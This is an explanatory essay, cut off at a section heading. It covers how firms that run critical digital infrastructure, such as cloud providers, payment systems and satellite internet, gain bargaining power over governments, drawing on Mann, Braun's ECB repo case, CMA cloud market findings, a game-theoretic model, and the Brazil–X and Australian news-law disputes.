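# How control of critical digital infrastructure can give a firm political power without visible authority

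## What infrastructural power means and how a private firm can hold it

Governments do much of their work through digital systems that private companies own and run. Such a company holds no public office, but it can influence whether a government's decisions are carried out. Sociologists and political scientists call this influence infrastructural power. They took the term from the study of states, so applying it to companies needs some justification.

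A hypothetical ministry pays pensions to two million people. It uses a cloud provider, a firm that rents out computing, storage and software run in its own data centres, to hold the pension records and the software that turns them into a monthly payment file. Three days before payday, the provider suspends the ministry's account. Perhaps a fraud filter flagged the account by mistake, the two sides disagree about an invoice, or the provider's home government has told it to drop the ministry. The pension law has not changed, the treasury has the money and the civil servants are at work, but they cannot produce the payment file, so nobody gets a pension.

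Political power, in the plain sense, means getting one's way over someone else's resistance. Ralph Schroeder's *Introduction* to a book of essays on the sociologist Michael Mann calls this the power of "A over B" and contrasts it with collective power, which people gain by cooperating and can use on third parties or on nature. A cloud contract gives the ministry collective power by letting it do things it could not do with its own machines. The same contract may give the provider some power of A over B. If a failed cooling pump caused the outage, the pensioners are just as poor, but nobody got their way. If the provider wanted the minister to withdraw a bill, and she withdrew it to get the account back, the provider exercised power. A minister might also never draft the bill because she remembers last year's suspension, and that case is the hardest to document.

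The minister has a more familiar kind of power, visible authority. It comes with a public office or mandate, its holder exercises it under published rules, and people can contest it by appeal or end it by removing the holder. An official who refuses a pension has to cite a rule, and the pensioner can challenge the refusal. The employee who suspends the ministry's account works under a contract with the ministry, and the pensioner is not a party to that contract.

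### Mann's two kinds of state power

Mann (1984), in *The autonomous power of the state*, distinguished two things people mean when they call a state powerful. Despotic power is the range of actions that rulers can take without routine, institutionalised negotiation with groups in society. Mann's example is the Red Queen, who can have people beheaded on command. Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to penetrate society and carry out its decisions throughout its territory. The Red Queen has little of this power, because she has difficulty reaching anyone out of her sight. A modern democracy has a great deal of it. It taxes income at source, stores and recalls information about everybody, and provides much of the population with a living through public jobs, family allowances and pensions.

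The two vary independently, so Mann crosses them in a table of four ideal types. Real states only approximate to them.

| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| **Low despotic power** | Feudal (medieval European states) | Bureaucratic (capitalist democracies) |
| **High despotic power** | Imperial (ancient Rome) | Authoritarian (the Soviet Union) |

A feudal ruler governed largely through infrastructure that magnates, clerics and towns provided by contract and controlled themselves. A bureaucratic state coordinates society through what Mann calls "its own infrastructure". Mann's table has no category for the pensions ministry, which reaches every pensioner in the country, as a bureaucratic state does, but relies on infrastructure that somebody else controls, as a feudal state did.

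Mann's theory still leaves room for a private firm to hold infrastructural power. He lists techniques that have extended the reach of states over the centuries. These are a centrally coordinated division of labour, literacy, coinage and standard weights, and faster transport and messages. Other groups can use them too. Writing in Mesopotamia began with scribes who kept accounts in the temple storehouses of city-states, and it later supported the first empires. Once alphabetic script had made writing simpler, traders and village priests took it up, and the small trading peoples who used it came to rival the despotic empires. Techniques have also moved from private firms to states. The Soviet state ran systems of accountancy and surveillance similar to those that capitalist enterprises had pioneered. Mann concludes that there is "virtually no technique which belongs necessarily to the state",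 or to civil society. On this view, a private company can hold the machinery of administration as naturally as a state can, and we have to explain who controls a technique at a given time and on what terms.

In the second volume of *The Sources of Social Power* (1993), Mann called infrastructural power "a two-way street". The channels a state uses to reach into society also let groups in society influence the state. An employer who deducts income tax from wages collects revenue for the tax office, which cannot easily do without the employer. Schroeder sums up the contrast as power "over" society versus power "through" it. *Mann, war, and cyberspace* (2018), an article on business and government in American cybersecurity, likewise treats infrastructural power as reciprocal, since firms and civic groups can use its channels to contest the state's projects.

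### Braun's reversal, and the case of the European Central Bank

Mann wrote mainly about what the state gains from this two-way relationship. Braun (2018), in *Central banking and the infrastructural power of finance*, asked what private firms gain from it. Existing research offered two explanations for why governments so often give the financial industry what it wants, and Braun thought a third was missing.

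One explanation is instrumental power, the influence a firm gains by deliberate political effort such as lobbying, funding and hiring officials. For example, a cloud provider uses instrumental power when it pays lobbyists to stop a bill.

Structural power requires no such effort. Firms need not organise or even make threats, because officials want growth and jobs, which depend on private investment, and so avoid measures that might frighten investors away. The political scientist Charles Lindblom gave the classic account of this privileged position of business in *Politics and Markets* (1977). He argued that in a market economy, company managers make decisions on which the whole public depends, such as what to produce and how many people to employ. A government has to induce managers to do these things well because it cannot simply order them to, so it listens to business in a way that it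 does not listen to other groups.

Infrastructural power, as Braun uses the term, arises when officials carry out their own policies through private systems, a reliance he calls infrastructural entanglement. Officials protect these systems because harming them would make their own policy tools less effective. Braun classes infrastructural power as a sub-type of structural power because both rest on the state's dependence. He distinguishes the two by whether officials fear a weaker economy, as under structural power, or losing control over it.

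His main case concerns the European Central Bank (ECB) and the market for repos. In a repo, short for sale and repurchase agreement, a bank sells securities for cash and promises to buy them back on a set date at a slightly higher price. The difference is the interest, so the deal amounts to a secured loan. The ECB steers the economy by influencing the rate at which banks lend to one another. Because that rate is a market price, the ECB cannot set it by decree and has to influence it by trading. The ECB and the national central banks chose repo-type transactions as their standard way of supplying banks with reserves. In mid-2000 only 700 to 800 banks, roughly a tenth of those with access, dealt with the central banks directly. The rest got their money from other banks, so the ECB's policy reached most of the banking system through a private market.

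After the financial crisis of 2008, the European Commission proposed a tax on financial transactions. Its draft of early 2013, which eleven member states supported, would have taxed repos and other instruments at 0.1%. The Commission argued that repos contributed to excessive borrowing in good times and made the system unstable. The ECB objected that the tax would reduce repo trading, obstruct the flow of central bank money around the euro area and so interfere with monetary policy. By the end of 2016, the finance ministers of the ten states still taking part had agreed to exempt repos. In September 2017, when Braun finished his article, the EU's Council of ministers had not yet approved even the weakened tax.

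Braun argues from the order of events that this was not just successful lobbying. The banks did lobby, and one of their associations commissioned a consultancy report that warned of damage to monetary policy. But the lobbyists themselves said the Commission had shut them out while it drafted the proposal, and Jean-Claude Trichet, then the ECB's president, had spoken against such a tax before the Commission published its first version in 2011. Structural power does not explain the split very well either. The Commission and the ECB both wanted growth and financial stability, so a general fear for the economy should have moved both of them. But the Commission governs by issuing directives and regulations, while the ECB governs by buying and selling in the market that the tax would have hit.

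Braun's evidence is suggestive, and he acknowledges that "definite proof remains elusive". He has no admission of motive from the ECB and no comparison case in which it did not depend on repos. ECB officials may have objected to a repo tax simply because they believed that liquid markets are good for everybody. Finance ministries also came to worry that the tax would make government bonds harder to trade and borrowing more expensive. Braun counts this as a separate instance of infrastructural power, but it makes the ECB's own contribution harder to isolate. One way to test his account is to see whether central banks are less eager to defend markets they do not need for monetary policy, such as derivatives, since officials with a general faith in markets would have no reason to treat those markets differently.

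Entanglement also gave the ECB leverage over the banks. When the American investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, its German subsidiary had pledged €8.5 billion of collateral to the euro area's central banks, mostly asset-backed securities, which are bonds whose value depends on a pool of loans. The ECB lacked the data to value these securities, so it made reporting on every underlying loan a condition of continuing to accept them. Issuers objected to the cost and the loss of confidentiality, but they complied. Asset-backed securities made up 24% of the assets that banks had pledged to the central banks, and the banks needed the central banks to keep accepting them. When two sides depend on each other in this way, bargaining determines which one gives in.

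### Whether a company can hold this power

Nobody could have switched off the repo market. Its power consisted in the ECB's reasons for protecting it, and the banks had to do very little. A cloud provider is a single operator, an organisation that decides day to day who may use a system and how, and it can close an account. Alina Utrata draws attention to this difference in *Oligarchic sovereignty* (2025), a forum by Atal, Taggart and colleagues on the owners of large technology companies. Lobbying and the threat of disinvestment both work by changing an official's mind, she argues, whereas a firm that controls a computer system on which a state depends can skip the official altogether. (Utrata attaches the labels "structural" and "instrumental" the other way round from Braun, which can confuse anyone who reads the two together.)

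Applying the term "infrastructural power" to a company extends Mann's usage. *State Infrastructural Power*, an article on how to define and measure his concept, identifies three readings, all of which concern states: the capabilities of the central state, its territorial reach, and its effects on society. Braun applied the term to markets. *Virtual sovereignty?*, an article on digital platforms in the United States, goes a step further by applying it to single operators, and adds that the platforms have this power without legitimacy. It also counts the platforms' use of personal data to shape what people think and do as infrastructural power. That is a much larger claim, and a failed pension payment would not be evidence for it.

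A narrower definition is easier to test. A firm holds infrastructural power over a government to the extent that the government can carry out its decisions only through a system the firm runs, and the firm has discretion over whether and how that system works. Both conditions are necessary. A common carrier, which the law requires to serve all customers on equal terms, may be indispensable but have little discretion. Another firm may have complete discretion over a service that no public body depends on.

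Mann gave reasons to doubt that companies rule in the way states do. General Motors, he wrote, "does not rule the territory around Detroit". It rules the assembly of cars and some of the economic prospects of its employees, shareholders and customers. Companies compete with one another, and each controls a specialised function that it tries to sell wherever there is demand, regardless of borders. Where an economic body did rule land and people, as the medieval manor did, it either answered to a state above it or took on political tasks such as running courts and raising soldiers, and so became a small state itself. Big organisations can keep watch on a state that they have propped up, but they could not do its job without becoming a different kind of organisation.

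Some technology entrepreneurs would like to make that change. Maha Rafi Atal opens the forum with a 2021 plan by Steve Sisolak, then governor of Nevada. It would have let technology companies impose taxes and set up their own school districts and courts if they bought at least 78 square miles of land and invested $1 billion. The plan met instant opposition, and Sisolak soon backed down. Utrata finds such schemes unoriginal, because the East India Company did the same thing first, and unnecessary, because a firm that runs a government's computers has a political tool that requires no land.

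This is the better reply to Mann. His argument shows that General Motors cannot replace the state, but it leaves open whether the state can act without the company. A police force keeps the cars it has bought even if the manufacturer refuses to sell it more, whereas a ministry that rents its computing is left with only the backups it has kept if the provider stops service. The provider doesn't need territory to have this power over the ministry, because the ministry acts partly through the provider's system.

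The reply has limits. In the pensions case, the provider can stop the payments, but it cannot raise them or make a law about who should receive them. If the data centre is in the country, the government can also send in the police. The provider's power is closer to a veto than to rule, and it may be able to use that veto only once before the customer leaves. How useful such a veto is depends on the system.

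### The layers of digital infrastructure

Digital infrastructure comes in layers, and different firms may run each of them.

| Layer | What operators run | What a government does through it |
|---|---|---|
| Cables and satellites | Undersea and land cables, satellite links | Communicates with embassies, troops and remote districts |
| Data centres and cloud | Rented computing and storage | Keeps its records and runs its services |
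| Payments and identity | Card networks, bank messaging, log-in and digital identity systems | Pays benefits, collects fees, checks who is applying |
| Software platforms | Operating systems, app stores, office software, social networks | Writes documents, publishes notices, distributes public apps |
| AI models | General-purpose systems that produce text, analysis and code | Drafts, translates, sorts cases, searches large bodies of material |

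Each layer depends on others. An AI model needs compute (the processing capacity of specialised chips in data centres), and its users reach it over cables. An AI company can therefore supply a ministry while itself depending on a cloud provider. Some firms operate in several layers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell both cloud services and access to AI models.

The layers also differ in how easily a customer can leave. A ministry can buy connections from two network carriers and send its traffic over the second when the first fails. But moving years of records from one provider's database to another's requires a project with its own budget and deadline, and it may finish late.

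Governments already rely substantially on the cloud layer. In the same forum, Sarah Logan reports that Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure together hold 63% of the global market, with Amazon alone at 30%. She also reports that Indonesia has moved its entire immigration service to Amazon's cloud and that the Philippine police have moved their licensing services there. According to Utrata, Amazon claimed in 2020 to host services for more than 6,000 government agencies. These figures show that governments use the cloud heavily, but not how many of those agencies would be helpless without it, because a customer count gives a public website the same weight as a border control system.

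### Why it goes unnoticed

Few people could name the firm that stores their pension records. The sociologist Susan Leigh Star gave a general reason in *The Ethnography of Infrastructure* (1999). People use infrastructure to do something else, so they do not notice it until it breaks, as when a server goes down or a flood washes out a bridge.

Star noted that this depends on who is looking. A railway engineer works on rails every day, and a person in a wheelchair notices a flight of stairs. In the pensions case, the ministry's technicians may have worried about the provider for years, but parliament and the newspapers learn of the contract on the day the money fails to arrive, when the ministry has the least time to negotiate.

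Voters and courts can check only power they know about, and they have little reason to ask about a system that works. While the repo tax was under discussion, ECB officials briefed market participants on the proposal in "contact groups" of about 20 finance professionals each, which met quarterly at the bank. The ECB published summaries of these meetings, so Braun could trace what officials presented there, but he still calls the groups little known.

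Star's point has a further implication that goes beyond her essay. Suspending an account draws attention to the operator because it breaks something, but an operator can copy the traffic it carries or change a default setting without breaking anything. Anyone who studies only outages and suspensions will miss these uses of its position, which may be the ones it can keep up for longest.

Four questions help to compare one case with another. The pensions ministry supplies an example for each.

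1. What can the operator do? The provider can suspend the account. Whether it can also read the pension records or alter them depends on how the ministry has encrypted them and who holds the keys.
2. Who would notice? Two million pensioners would notice a missed payment within hours. Possibly nobody outside the provider would notice that one of its employees had looked at the records.
3. Who can overrule the operator? A domestic court might order the provider to restore the account. The order is worth less if the data centre is abroad and a foreign government required the suspension.
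4. How long would replacing the operator take? If the ministry keeps a tested copy of its system elsewhere, perhaps a day. If it has only the data and must rebuild the software, the pensioners could be waiting for months.

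## How dependence on one operator becomes bargaining power over a government

The longer it would take a government to replace an operator, the more the government will tolerate to keep it. The operator can exploit this if it can credibly threaten to stop the service. Making that threat credible is difficult because the operator would lose the government's payments if it carried it out.

### How a customer gets stuck

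Digital services are expensive to set up but cheap to extend to more customers. Suppose a firm spends €100 million on a piece of software and €1 on each customer it adds. Its average cost per customer is €101 with one million customers and €11 with ten million. To break even, a newcomer with one million customers would have to charge about nine times as much as an established firm with ten million.

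Cloud services follow the same pattern less sharply, since every extra customer uses some machines and electricity. *Cloud services market investigation* (2025), by Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), found that a new provider must spend large sums on data centres, networks and servers, and could not recover most of the money if it failed. Larger providers also have lower average costs.

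Network effects, which occur when each user makes a service more useful to the others, also encourage dependence on one operator. Shops accept a payment card because many people carry it, and people carry it because many shops accept it. The effect is weaker and less direct in the cloud. Engineers learn the largest providers' tools and software firms write programs that work with them, so new customers who choose those providers can hire staff and buy software more easily.

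Scale and network effects explain why a few providers grow large, but not why an unhappy customer stays with one of them. For that we need switching costs, which include everything a user must spend or lose to move from one operator to another. A customer moves only if the gain from moving, discounted to today's value, exceeds the switching cost:

b/(1+r) + b/(1+r)² + … + b/(1+r)ⁿ > S

Here b is the yearly gain, r the discount rate, n the number of years the customer looks ahead, and S the switching cost. Suppose the pensions ministry could save €2 million a year for five years by moving to a cheaper provider. At a discount rate of 5% a year, those savings are worth about €8.7 million today. If rewriting the software, retraining the staff and running two systems side by side would cost €10 million, the ministry stays with its current provider.

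The ministry's present provider can make the same calculation. It could raise its price by another €300,000 a year before the ministry had a reason to leave. It could also ask for something other than money, as long as the minister would mind that less than a bill for €1.3 million. The switching cost would then give the provider a small amount of political power.

This calculation leaves out the time needed to move. If moving takes eighteen months and the provider can stop the service tomorrow, the ministry cannot simply pay €10 million and leave, because pensioners would get nothing until the move was complete. The ministry's bargaining position then depends on how much damage eighteen months without the service would do.

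According to the CMA, less than 1% of cloud customers change provider each year. Those who want to leave face egress fees, which providers charge for moving data out of their clouds. These fees burden most the customers who store a lot of data relative to what they spend. Providers' features and interfaces also differ, so customers have trouble comparing or replacing services, and their staff's skills may not carry over. Many customers told the CMA that the costs of moving or of using several clouds outweigh the benefits. Large customers use several clouds more often than small ones, but they generally still spend most of their money with one provider.

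Customers may also switch rarely because they are satisfied, and they did praise the quality and innovation they get. The CMA still concluded that competition was working badly, partly because Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had for years earned returns substantially above their cost of capital. But it found that discounts for customers who commit to spending a certain amount did not harm competition. Both companies rejected the report, according to ITPro's *‘Misses the mark’: Microsoft, AWS hit out at CMA cloud competition report*.

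### Who supplies Europe's cloud

Amazon, Microsoft and Google held 70% of the European cloud market in mid-2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025). European providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to about 15% in 2022 and has stayed there since. Their revenues more than tripled between 2017 and 2024, but the market grew sixfold. SAP and Deutsche Telekom, the largest European providers, have 2% each, while American providers invest about €10 billion in Europe every quarter.

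TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026) gives the same three companies' worldwide share as 61% in the third quarter of 2026. Europe seems to depend on them more than the world as a whole does, although the two figures are more than a year apart.

The CMA separately examined the bottom layer of the cloud market, where providers rent out basic computing, storage and networking. Across the United Kingdom and the European Economic Area, Microsoft and AWS each held between 30% and 40% of this layer in 2024, and Google held between 5% and 10%. The CMA expects this concentration to last. It also found that Microsoft's position in one layer strengthens its position in another. Many organisations cannot or will not give up Microsoft's server and office software, which is often more expensive or less convenient to use on a rival's cloud. Microsoft can charge AWS and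 Google more for some products than it charges some of its own cloud customers.

Governments are in the same position as other customers. Microsoft and AWS appear to be the largest suppliers to the British public sector. Tech Policy Press' *UK Cloud Regulator Opts for Voluntary Commitments, Launches Microsoft Investigation* (2026) reports that smaller providers complained that the biggest ones have unfair access to politicians and senior civil servants. Such access would be a form of instrumental power, which can help a firm win the contract that later makes a government dependent on it.

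A provider's market share is only a rough guide to its bargaining power over a government. A ministry whose records sit with a provider is just as dependent on it whether the provider has 15% of the market or 90%. Market share matters more for what alternatives the ministry has. Rules on switching providers are meant to make those alternatives easier to use.

On 20 October 2025, a fault in AWS's data centres in northern Virginia disrupted services in many countries for much of the day. Amazon traced it to the automated system that keeps track of network addresses for one of its databases. The system left an address record empty, so programs could no longer find the database, and other AWS services that relied on it also failed. In Britain, the fault caused problems for Lloyds Bank customers and users of the tax authority's website. The outage was accidental, but a government whose own website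 fails in this way learns roughly how much disruption the operator could cause by deliberately refusing service.

### When a threat to withdraw is credible

Khomyanin and Prüfer (2026), in *From Economic to Political Power*, asked when a government that depends on a firm will tolerate something it would otherwise forbid. In their model, a government and a single firm can both build infrastructure such as internet access. Everyone wants a connection, and the government loses support when people don't have one. The firm can build more cheaply than the government, but it also wants to pursue a harmful political activity, such as giving a platform to radical politicians who reject liberal democracy. The government can forbid the activity, and the ban would be fully effective.

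They play in five steps:

1. The firm signs a contract to connect a certain share of the population at a fixed price.
2. The government builds its own share.
3. The firm launches the political activity or leaves it alone.
4. The government forbids the activity or tolerates it.
5. The firm builds its share or refuses to.

This order gives the firm a chance to bargain because, by step 5, the government has already built some infrastructure, but too little to serve the country without the firm.

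The opening is still useless to the firm if the game is played only once. At step 5 the firm profits by building and earns nothing by refusing, whatever the government did at step 4, so it will build. The government knows this and can ban the activity without risking a refusal. The firm foresees the ban, so it avoids the cost of launching the activity.

Playing a fixed number of rounds does not help the firm. Suppose both sides know that their relationship will end after ten years. In year ten the firm will build even if the government forbids the activity, for the reason just given, so the government will forbid it. In year nine the firm might want to refuse to build to look tough, but that would gain it nothing in year ten, so it builds in year nine as well. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year, so the firm's threat to refuse is never credible.

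If neither side knows when the relationship will end, a reputation for toughness could always be useful later. Khomyanin and Prüfer describe a pair of strategies that support each other. The firm responds to any ban by refusing to build for one round, then resumes business as usual. The government tolerates the activity as long as the firm has always carried out this punishment. If the firm ever fails to punish a ban, the government concludes that the firm was bluffing, builds everything itself from then on and forbids the activity permanently.

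The firm therefore has to weigh one round's profit against all later rounds. Say it earns 0.18 a round from infrastructure and its owner values the political activity at 0.5 a round after costs. If the firm builds in spite of a ban, it gets 0.18 now and nothing afterwards. Refusing means nothing now and 0.68 in every later round. It refuses if a euro in the next round is worth at least 21 cents to it today, so even a rather impatient firm would do so. Generally, the threshold is

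δ ≥ π/(2π + X − ξ)

where δ is the value today of one euro in the next round, π the profit from infrastructure, X what the activity is worth to the firm's owner, and ξ the cost of launching it. The threshold falls as the owner cares more about politics. An owner who cares only about profit has no reason to launch the activity in the first place.

In the model, the threat can work but does not have to. Khomyanin and Prüfer acknowledge that an indefinitely repeated game has many equilibria, meaning combinations of strategies in which neither side gains by changing its strategy alone. In another equilibrium, the government forbids the activity in every round and the firm only sells infrastructure, as in the single game. The model does not establish which of these two equilibria the sides would settle on.

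### How much the government will tolerate

The government compares what it loses in the round when the firm refuses to build with the harm it suffers from the activity. To get a formula, Khomyanin and Prüfer assume that connecting a share I of the population costs the government I² and the firm τI². The government then tolerates the activity if

(1+γ)² / (2(1+τ)²) ≥ ρX

The symbols mean the following:

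- γ (gamma) runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the government's fate depends on citizens who lack the service. It is high in democracies and low in autocracies.
- τ (tau) lies between 0 and 1 and gives the firm's cost as a fraction of the government's cost for the same work. At 0.5 the firm builds at half the cost.
- X is the political activity, measured by its worth to the firm's owner. It stands for any such activity, although the social network called X inspired the paper.
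- ρ (rho) is the weight of that activity for the government, so ρX is the harm as the government feels it.

The left side is the most harm the government will accept. Khomyanin and Prüfer call this the firm's economic power, which caps the firm's political power. The table shows this value for two governments that face the same firm, with τ = 0.5.

| | More accountable (γ = 0.8) | Less accountable (γ = 0.2) |
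|---|---|---|
| Share of population to connect | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Government builds | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Firm builds | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Service lost if the firm refuses | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Political damage from people left without it | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| Payment to the firm saved | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| **Net loss, or most harm tolerated** | **0.72** | **0.32** |

The more accountable government will put up with more than twice as much harm. It wants to connect more people, so it orders more from the firm and has more to lose. It also suffers more politically for each person left without service. An autocrat who can ignore those people has less reason to give in.

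This conclusion assumes that both governments mind the harm equally, but an accountable government may well mind it more. Later in their paper, Khomyanin and Prüfer themselves assume that ρ rises with γ. Suppose the harm has a weight of 0.9 for the accountable government and 0.2 for the other. Then the accountable government forbids the activity, since 0.9 exceeds 0.72, and the less accountable one allows it. Democracies have more to lose from a withdrawal, but the model does not show that they give in more often.

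Half of the firm's leverage comes from surprise, because the government has already built too little when the firm refuses. If the accountable government had built all 0.9 itself, it would have been only 0.36 worse off than with the firm's help, which is half of 0.72. The ratio is the same for any values of γ and τ. (One appendix of the paper confuses the two quantities and prints a 4 where the formula has a 2.) A ministry with a tested backup that it could switch on at once would take away the half of its provider's leverage that comes from surprise.

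Khomyanin and Prüfer point out that an owner with plenty of money and strong political aims has an incentive to build more connections than is efficient, because the more there are, the more harm the government will accept to keep them. A government short of money would find such an investment especially attractive. When the network opens, the government might be unable to tell whether the owner invested out of generosity or to gain leverage.

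In the model, the government cannot turn to a competing firm or seize the equipment. Either option would lower the ceiling on the firm's bargaining power. Khomyanin and Prüfer account for possible seizure when they list the circumstances that favour a firm, which include having few assets in the country and an owner who lives elsewhere.

### A threat that nobody hears

As long as both sides follow these strategies, the government never forbids the activity and the firm never refuses to build. An observer sees a well-run public contract and a political activity that the authorities leave alone. There may be no written threat that could leak, because the firm never needed to make one.

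*Corporate Power Beyond Lobbying*, an article in the journal American Affairs, describes the same kind of influence, known as structural power, in the bank rescues of 2008. The governments, supervisors and central banks of the United States and five European countries mostly drew up the rescue plans themselves, often against the will of banks that claimed to need only temporary financing. The article argues that governments would have rescued the banks even if the bankers had taken no part, because a collapse threatened the whole economy.

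The theory is hard to test because this pressure is invisible. A government that tolerates a firm's activity because it fears the firm will withdraw its service behaves just like one that approves of the activity or has never thought about it. If we read every quiet relationship between a ministry and its supplier as hidden pressure, no evidence could count against the theory.

The model predicts that the tolerance will shrink when the government becomes less dependent on the firm, for example because it has built a backup or found another supplier. If officials start enforcing a rule against the firm soon after they can do without it, dependence probably held them back before, whereas if they still ignore the rule, they probably never cared much about it. Internal documents could show which explanation is right in a particular case, but researchers may have to wait decades for them.

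### Whether tolerance feeds on itself

So far accountability, γ, has been fixed. Khomyanin and Prüfer then let the tolerated activity weaken democracy, for instance by spreading misinformation and distrust. In each round that the activity runs, γ falls by γ(1−γ), which leaves γ². A country that starts at 0.8 drops to 0.64, then 0.41, then 0.17. The loss in a single round is largest at 0.5, so Khomyanin and Prüfer expect half-democratic countries to erode fastest.

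At γ = 1, however, the loss is zero, because one squared is still one. The paper claims that democracy declines from this starting point, which its own function rules out. Any starting point below 1 would fix the mistake. A country that begins at 0.99, for example, falls below 0.1 after eight rounds.

The claim that eroding accountability makes governments more tolerant of harm has a more serious problem. A less accountable government depends less on the firm, which lowers the most harm it will accept. Whether it becomes more tolerant therefore depends on how quickly it stops caring about the harm. The table compares a government whose concern stays at 0.5 with one whose concern fades in proportion to γ.

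| Round | γ | Most harm tolerated | Harm felt, constant concern | Harm felt, fading concern (0.6γ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

If concern stays constant, the government bans the activity in round 3 and the erosion stops there, but if concern fades, the government never bans it. Khomyanin and Prüfer's formal result covers both cases. The downward spiral in their summary occurs only if concern fades, and nobody has measured which case is closer to the truth.

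The equation also includes spending on public media, which raises γ a little each round and so offsets some of the damage. The effect depends heavily on when the spending starts. When γ is 0.8, the activity lowers it by 0.16 a round, so spending that adds 0.2 reverses the decline. When γ is 0.5, the activity lowers it by 0.25, and the same spending only slows the decline, which levels off at about 0.28.

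The evidence for this part of the theory is indirect. Khomyanin and Prüfer cite research finding that regimes halfway between democracy and autocracy are the most prone to conflict and upheaval. That fits the shape of their curve, but these regimes could be fragile for many reasons unrelated to a digital platform.

### Brazil against X and Starlink

A 2024 conflict between Brazil's Supreme Court and the social network X, formerly Twitter, prompted the model. The court had ordered X to restrict accounts accused of spreading misinformation, hate speech and attacks on democratic institutions. X complied at first, but in April its owner, Elon Musk, called the orders illegal censorship and had the blocks removed. The court threatened daily fines, which totaled more than US$3 million by September, and banned X nationwide when the company failed to appoint a legal representative in Brazil.

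Musk also controls Starlink, which provides satellite internet access. The court treated X and Starlink as a single economic group and froze Starlink's accounts to collect X's fines. Starlink told the telecoms regulator that it would not block X until it got its accounts back, but it blocked X when it risked losing its licence. *From Economic Power to Political Power* (2025), an earlier version of Khomyanin and Prüfer's paper, reports that Musk and X also gave in after weeks of mounting penalties and met all the court's demands to have the ban lifted.

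Khomyanin and Prüfer find that the case meets all six of their conditions for a firm to gain political power. Brazil holds competitive elections and has budget problems. Starlink's technology has a clear advantage in remote areas, and Musk is extremely rich, has strong political aims and lives abroad. He still lost, so if all six conditions favoured him, they must leave out something that matters.

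Starlink's small size in Brazil may be one reason its bargaining power there was limited. In the worked example, the firm always builds more than half of the infrastructure because it is the more efficient of the two builders. In Brazil, Starlink had a little over 300,000 users in a population of 212 million. Most Brazilian voters would hardly have noticed a shutdown, but it would have been a catastrophe for remote and indigenous communities, since only 11% of people in the Amazon region have a good connection. It would also have disrupted the government's own work there.

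Starlink also stood to lose its bank accounts and licence in Brazil, both of which it needed to serve customers there. This gave the court as much leverage over Starlink as Starlink had over the country.

The decision also lay with judges, who do not stand for election, whereas the government in the model fears voters. Khomyanin and Prüfer reply that the court applies laws passed by legislators who do answer to the public. That is true, but a judge who imposes a ban does not lose his seat if villages in the Amazon go offline. An independent court may therefore protect a democracy from the pressure that its elected politicians feel.

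Musk never explicitly threatened to cut off Brazil's satellite internet. Starlink refused to block a website, which is a milder step than refusing to serve a country, and it kept its service running. The case resembles the single game more than the repeated one, because the authorities forbade the activity and the firm stayed in business. In the model, both sides know each other's position exactly, so an open fight like this should not happen. The simplest explanation is that Musk misjudged how far the court would go. Starlink's position was much stronger in Ukraine, where an army at war depended on it.

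### Australia's news law

In 2021 Australia planned to make large technology companies pay news publishers for their content. Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country but eventually reached agreements with publishers. Facebook (now Meta) carried out its threat to block news for Australian users that February, and the block also took down pages belonging to health departments and emergency services.

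The block lasted about a week. The Australian government agreed to amend its bill so that, before applying the law to a platform, the treasurer would have to consider the deals the platform had already made with publishers. Parliament passed the amended bill, which gave the companies a way to avoid its toughest provisions by paying publishers under contracts they negotiated themselves.

Meta got a better result in Australia than Musk got in Brazil, even though Australians could still read the news on the publishers' own websites. But Meta was objecting to a law about its own business and asking for changes that would save it money, whereas the firm in the model uses infrastructure to protect an unrelated political activity. Australia shows that withdrawing a service can help a firm win a concession on regulation, which is a more ordinary aim and probably a more common one.

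Khomyanin and Prüfer looked for cases closer to their model and found hardly any. OpenAI's chief executive threatened in 2023 to leave the European Union over its planned AI Act, then backed down, but that threat also concerned regulation of the firm's own product. Older utilities have used their position to improve their contracts. After a cyclone in the Indian state of Orissa, the electricity company AES refused to make critical repairs because it considered the costs too high for the returns. Khomyanin and Prüfer describe well-documented threats by traditional firms for political ends unrelated to their business as "virtually nonexistent". They attribute this to shareholders, who rarely accept lower profits for the sake of somebody's ideology. Shareholders restrain a firm less when one very rich owner controls it.

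### Market power and political influence in the statistics

A handful of confrontations cannot show how often economic power turns into political power. Khomyanin and Prüfer summarise three statistical studies that cover far more firms and countries but measure different things.

Prat, Valletti and Cowgill (2022) studied American companies between 1999 and 2017 and found that lobbying by firms and their industry associations rose significantly after mergers and stayed higher. Shahshahani and McCarty (2023), who also studied American lobbying, found little evidence that lobbying becomes more concentrated as an industry does, or that small firms lose their voice. Both results can be true, since a merged firm may lobby more while its smaller rivals keep lobbying too.

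Neither result shows whether the lobbying worked. The American Affairs article cites a large study of randomly chosen issues in Washington by Frank Baumgartner and colleagues, who found almost no relationship between the money spent on an issue and a change in policy. One reason is that rich and poor groups often end up on the same side. The finding is evidence against equating lobbying with power, but it provides little evidence about operators that a government cannot do without, since they may not need to lobby.

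Using data on 80 countries from 1990 to 2019, Basihos (2025) attributes about a quarter of the observed decline in democracy to the growing market power of large firms, and finds that income inequality does not explain the effect. Firms with high markups and plenty of money were also more likely to have political connections. This is the broadest evidence that economic power can damage democracy, but the link works largely through the money that dominant firms accumulate. Markups measure how far a firm's prices exceed its costs, and a firm that runs no digital infrastructure, such as a cement maker, can also have high ones. To test for infrastructural power, a researcher would need to know which public services each government runs on which firm's systems, and how long it would take to move them.

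## Withholding service

Firms hardly ever withdraw a service to win a political argument unrelated to their business, but they do cut off users for breaking a contract, embarrassing the firm or doing something its owner considers dangerous. Governments order some cut-offs, as the European Union did when it barred several Russian banks from the SWIFT payment-messaging network. In the WikiLeaks, Starlink and Microsoft cases, the firms made the decision themselves, although by 2026 there was dispute over who made the decision in the Ukraine case.

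### How an operator cuts off a user

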